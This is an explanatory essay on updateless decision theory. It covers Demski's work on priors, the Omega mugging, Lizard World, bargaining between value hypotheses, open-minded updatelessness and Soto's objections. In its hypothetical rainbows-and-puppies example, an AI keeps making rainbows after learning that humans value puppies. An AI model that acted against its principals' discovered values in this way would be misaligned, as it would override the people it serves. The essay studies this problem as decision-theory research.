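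For example, let f(t) be the square root of t, rounded down. Suppose the woman learns on day 2 that she lives on Earth, and sees the coin land tails on day 10. From day 4 on, she ignores the lizards. On day 99 she uses her beliefs from day 9, before she saw the toss, so she pays Omega. On day 100 her prior includes the toss, so she stops paying. If Omega tosses a new coin on day 900, she uses her beliefs from day 30 and pays again, provided that by day 30 she had learned enough about Omega to trust it.

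This compromise seems sensible, but the delay is arbitrary. If f(t) were half of t, she would stop paying on day 20. Demski uses Eventual Learning to show that UDT can refuse to learn in a way that seems bad, and that people who apply UDT to a problem usually assume the agent has already learned what problem it faces. He doesn't claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning.

Judged by her original prior, the woman also loses money when she stops paying Omega, and she loses the lizards' reward. On day 0, she would have bound herself to ignore what she later learned if she could have.

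We could instead keep UDT and allow only priors under which it ends up behaving as if it had learned. That would exclude priors that give too much weight to endless muggings or generous lizards. But as Demski acknowledges, nothing we know about reality forbids such things, so we might be telling people to hold false beliefs. He compares the restriction to the common assumption in theories of learning that no mistake is permanent. He also speculates that an agent with limited computing power can believe in only finitely many connections between possible worlds at once, which might restrict priors enough without an extra assumption.

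The same question of timing arises for mathematics. In the earlier *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski proposed running a logical inductor for a short time and using its prices to choose a policy for how to use the prices from a longer run. If the first run is too short, its prices may be close to arbitrary, but if it is too long, they may already reflect the digit of pi that Omega will ask about. Demski doesn't expect this method to provide the insights that a real solution would.

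### Two candidates for the human prior

In an imaginary dialogue, Demski supposes that we have discovered exactly what humans value and can build an AI that follows UDT. We only have to give it a prior. If the prior is too broad, the AI will make sacrifices for worlds we don't believe in, such as Lizard World. If it already contains too much knowledge, the AI will turn down bargains we would have accepted, such as Omega's. The natural choice is our own prior, which is broad enough to treat the coin as fair but gives Lizard World almost no weight.

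We can't write down our own prior, though. Suppose we have narrowed it down to two candidates, P1 and P2, and the AI will be able to work out which one is ours. We could give the AI an equal mixture of the two as its prior and let it follow UDT. Demski imagines a case where our actual prior is P1, and P2 is so bad that even this mixture leads to what we would consider a catastrophe.

Lizard World provides a milder version. Suppose P1 gives it almost no weight and P2 gives it 50%, so the equal mixture gives it about 25%. If the lizards reward the AI only if it would refuse Omega on Earth whichever prior turns out to be ours, the AI should refuse when the reward is more than $14,850, which is three times $4,950. It will refuse even after it learns that our prior is P1, although according to P1 it should pay.

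So we would want the AI to update on which prior is ours while remaining updateless about the coin. Demski then applies the same reasoning to people. We aren't certain what our own prior is either, so we should revise it as we learn more and follow UDT with the best version so far.

Demski thinks that "our own prior" isn't quite the right description, because we are trying to discover which prior we ought to endorse. This requires a standard for priors that doesn't come from the prior itself. A strict subjectivist would say that a coin lands one way or the other and that "50%" only describes someone's ignorance. Demski replies that when we apply UDT to the mugging, we assume that 50% is correct. He means roughly that the toss belongs to a natural series in which about half the tosses land heads, with no further pattern that he could exploit.

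That standard works for coins, and fairly well for remote digits of pi. It is hard to extend to Goldbach's conjecture or utilitarianism, because neither belongs to an obvious series of similar cases.

### Rainbows and puppies

Vladimir Slepnev objected that ordinary UDT can already learn such things. He imagined two envelopes, one containing $100 and the other leading to a loss of $10,000. Only a long calculation can reveal which is which. Without updating its prior, an AI that follows UDT will choose the policy of doing the calculation and opening the $100 envelope, or opening neither if it runs out of time.

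Demski agreed that this works in some cases and answered with an example about values, which he developed further in *Geometric UDT* (2025). Suppose humans value either rainbows or puppies, with a 50% chance of each, and an AI can find out which within seconds of being switched on. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth only 90 if they value puppies, because puppies are harder to make. Whichever one humans don't value is worth nothing.

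Always making rainbows has an expected value of 50. Making whichever thing humans turn out to value is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95. UDT therefore chooses the policy we want.

But suppose that if rainbows are what matters, it also matters what the AI would have done had humans valued puppies, and vice versa. Demski calls such values "nosy neighbours". They can be mathematically well defined even if merely possible worlds don't exist. For example, someone in one world might run a detailed simulation of the other, or mathematics might include a description of both. Many moral views seem to be like this. Someone who thinks slavery is wrong usually thinks it would still be wrong if everyone approved of it.

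If the other world counts as much as the AI's own, the expected values change as follows.

| Policy | Only its own world counts | Both worlds count equally |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what humans value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what humans don't value | 0 | 95 |

If rainbows are the true value, a policy of always making them now scores 100 in each world, or 200 in total. The chance that they are is 50%, so the policy's expected score is 100. An AI using UDT therefore makes rainbows even after discovering beyond doubt that humans value puppies.

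This requires the other world to count for a lot. If it counts a fraction n as much as the AI's own world, always making rainbows is worth 50 + 50n, which exceeds 95 only when n is above 90%. But that threshold depends on the scale we use to compare rainbows with puppies. If we multiply the rainbow scores by ten, n only has to exceed 9%. As we saw with utilitarianism and its rivals, it is hard to justify one scale over another.

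### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski suggests treating the hypotheses as if they were people negotiating over the AI's policy. The AI starts from a fallback, which is what it would do if it updated on everything. It then chooses the policy with the highest value of

(gain over the fallback if rainbows matter) × (gain over the fallback if puppies matter)

This is the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule in game theory. Neither side has to accept less than its fallback.

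In the rainbow example, the fallback is to make what humans value. When both worlds count equally, this scores 100 if rainbows matter and 90 if puppies do. Any policy that makes more of one scores worse than the fallback if the other is what matters, so no bargain is possible and the AI keeps to the fallback.

The complete class theorem implies that this policy is best for some prior. Here, that prior gives rainbows a probability of 9/19, or about 47%. Demski calls such a prior "fair", in contrast to our "honest" prior of 50%. But all four policies have the same expected value under the fair prior, so the AI also needs the fallback to choose to make what humans value.

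A commenter thinks that always making rainbows is the right answer. If both hypotheses count both worlds equally, it doesn't matter which world we are in, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski replies that this would be true if our preferences really were half for rainbows and half for puppies. But he is imagining that we have definite values and don't know what they are, so we would want a guarantee that the AI will serve our true values, even if we currently estimate that a different policy has a higher expected value.

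The commenter's objection still has merit. If rainbows are our true value and both worlds count equally, always making rainbows scores 200 and the bargaining policy scores only 100, so bargaining isn't better for every set of values we might have. Bargaining is a cautious choice, like those made under Wald's maximin rule, because it protects us from scoring zero if we value puppies.

One hypothesis may also be the exact opposite of another. Any gain on the first is then a loss on the second, so the product can't be positive for every pair at once, and the method can't identify a policy that is a gain on all the others. If the prior is broad enough to include the opposite of every possible value, no bargain is possible. Demski suggests requiring agreement only from a coalition of hypotheses that very probably includes human values. Choosing that coalition would again depend on what we think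 humans might value.

His 2024 post applies the same idea to repeated muggings. Suppose the woman has $500 and Omega will ask five times about one coin toss. If she maximises the product of her final wealth after heads and after tails, she should pay twice.

| Times she pays | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
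| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

With a 50% prior and no bargaining, each payment adds $4,950 to her expected wealth, so she should pay all five times. The only prior that makes paying twice optimal gives heads a probability of 1/101, and on that prior every row of the table is equally good.

The result also depends on how much money she starts with. If she had $5,000, the product would be highest when she paid all five times. It depends on the fallback too, which Demski sets at zero wealth for both sides. If the fallback were to refuse Omega and keep the $500, the side that loses the toss would gain nothing by paying, so it would never agree. Demski acknowledges this and imagines that the payments are part of a larger bargain, which he hasn't worked out. He hopes that bargaining could also justify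 ignoring Lizard World because Lizard World demands too much from the other hypotheses, but he leaves this open.

### Possibilities nobody had considered

So far, the agent has known all the possibilities and only had to weigh them. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) asks what an updateless agent should do when it thinks of a possibility that its prior left out. Conditionalization doesn't cover this case, because it only redistributes credence among possibilities the agent already had in mind.

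Their example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or dare. Alice's opponent moves first, after predicting her policy perfectly. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the opponent swerves, −1 if she swerves and the opponent dares, and −10 if they crash. The opponent will dare if her policy is to swerve in response, but will swerve if her policy is to dare whatever happens. So Alice decides always to dare.

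She hasn't considered that some "crazy" opponents dare no matter what. If she faces one with probability p, always daring is worth −10p and being ready to swerve is worth −1, so she should be ready to swerve if p is above 10%.

Suppose Alice has made her decision and then sees the opponent dare. She thought this was impossible, and now it occurs to her that an opponent could be crazy. If she is "closed-minded", she sticks to her policy and crashes. If she is "open-minded", she works out the prior she should have had at the start if she had thought of crazy opponents, and follows the best policy for that prior. If she gives crazy opponents a 50% probability, daring is worth −5 and she swerves.

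An open-minded agent is still updateless. Suppose Alice concludes that her original prior for a crazy opponent should have been 5%. Always daring is then worth −0.5, which is better than −1, so she keeps daring. She does this even though she can infer from her opponent's dare that she is about to crash, since a normal opponent would have predicted her policy and swerved. The opponent's dare made her revise her prior only by giving her a new idea, and she didn't use it as evidence about which opponent she was facing.

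Much therefore depends on which prior she "should have had", which Macé and colleagues deliberately leave open. One popular proposal, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities fixed. Suppose someone gives utilitarianism 60% and deontology 40%, and then learns of virtue ethics. Reverse Bayesianism allows her to give virtue ethics 10%, which lowers the others to 54% and 36%, or 50%, which lowers them to 30% and 20%. Critics also deny that the ratios should always stay fixed, because a new possibility can be relevant to the comparison between the old ones.

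In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows* (2022), Pettigrew applies the usual arguments for Bayesian norms to cases where someone becomes aware of new possibilities. Those arguments all support the same norms for responding to evidence, but he finds that they support several different norms for growing awareness, some of which seem too weak and others too strong.

Open-mindedness also lets other people exploit Alice. A normal opponent who knows that Alice would assign 50% probability to crazy opponents if she thought of them can dare in order to put the idea in her head, and she will swerve. If she were closed-minded, the opponent would swerve. Macé and colleagues prove that no rule can always avoid this kind of exploitation and also always follow the policy that is best for the revised prior. They prefer the second aim. If Alice thinks she should have had the revised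 prior, she has to accept that following it will sometimes leave her worse off.

They also suggest that a person should be able to reconsider her commitments when she discovers better principles for choosing a prior. This is close to Demski's proposal that we revise our prior as we learn which one we endorse.

### Can we tell which updates are safe?

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on these problems, doubts that any general rule can tell us what to learn from. If we let our actions depend on a piece of information, others may exploit that dependence. If we don't, we avoid that exploitation but may be stuck with a foolish policy forever. To find out which information is safe to use, we would have to learn something, and that could be unsafe too. Even Demski's exception for learning about our own prior isn't safe, since someone could punish us for revising our view of which prior we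 endorse.

Soto concludes that researchers should study the particular priors humans have and the world we live in, rather than keep looking for a solution that works for every prior. They could look for reliable ways to get information from people, ask which kinds of reasoning tend to lead into traps, and collect facts about our surroundings that suggest which updates are harmless. Part of this work would be close to ethics, because we would have to decide which possible worlds we care about and which we are willing to give up.

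Demski accepts that we face this choice in any single decision, but he thinks that over many decisions we can get some of both benefits, as the woman does by paying Omega only some of the time. Soto replies that the woman still has to choose between the two benefits each time. They differ more over method. Demski is willing to assume explicitly that nobody punishes us for learning about our own prior, prove what he can, and then check that the resulting rule behaves reasonably when the assumption fails. He points out that Newton's theory of gravity, though replaced by Einstein's, gives nearly the same predictions in most practical cases.

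Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argues that a rational agent, even an updateless one, should never need to avoid information, because learning means responding to new information in the way your past self would have wanted. This fits the first version of the rainbow example, where the AI finds out what humans value and acts on it. Soto agrees that an updateless agent can look at anything, but he is concerned with which information it will allow to influence its actions. In the second version, the AI also learns what humans value but still makes rainbows because of its prior.

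Yudkowsky expects very intelligent agents to cooperate. Soto thinks this depends on their priors. In a game like Chicken, if each agent starts out fairly sure that the other will back down, both may commit to standing firm before they learn that they are wrong.

Dai thinks the difficulty has more to do with philosophy than with learning. He isn't sure that priors are subjective, and he thinks philosophers haven't finished working out what priors are or what they should contain. A reasonable prior would presumably give strange gods and lizards little weight from the start. This may well be right, but until that work is done, we still have to decide how much weight to give them.

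### What a general proof would need

Suppose we identify P1 as the human prior and build an AI that follows UDT with it. The AI's policy would then be the best one according to P1. That is useful to anyone whose prior is P1, but it gives someone whose prior is P2 no reason to approve of the policy. There may also not be a single human prior. One person in the surgeon example trusts moral intuitions and the other doesn't, and they might still disagree after careful reflection.

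A person's prior would also be hard to infer from her behavior. The two diners with different credences in the pro-fish theory made the same choices because they also used different scales. In the dialogue, Demski avoids this problem by assuming that we already know what humans value. In practice, an AI would have to estimate people's values and their prior together, and it would need a prior of its own to do so.

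A general proof would have to show that a procedure does well, or at least that agents would choose to keep using it, whichever prior they start from. Demski isn't aware of any proof that agents would keep using UDT whatever their prior. He suspects that an agent with a broad prior would replace its decision rule just because it knows so little, and that such an agent could recognize the problem with learning as well as we can.

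One commenter thinks the property probably fails even apart from this. A programmer may choose much as other humans would, while the AI she programs may, a thousand years later, choose much as other very advanced AIs would. Their decisions would then be connected to different agents elsewhere, so she might not want the AI to decide the way she did. Demski answers that a proof would have to assume that the world responds only to an agent's policy, not to how the agent arrived at it. The commenter considers this a big assumption. Demski expects every such proof to depend on some assumptions, and that would include the results Demski and colleagues sketched in 2025.

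Proving that a procedure does well would also require assuming a limit on how much the rewards in one possible world can depend on what the agent does in another. Without such a limit, for any way of learning we propose, we can describe lizards who punish it. Someone whose prior gives such lizards a 50% chance would reject the limit, and the proof would give her no reason to accept it because it assumes the limit.
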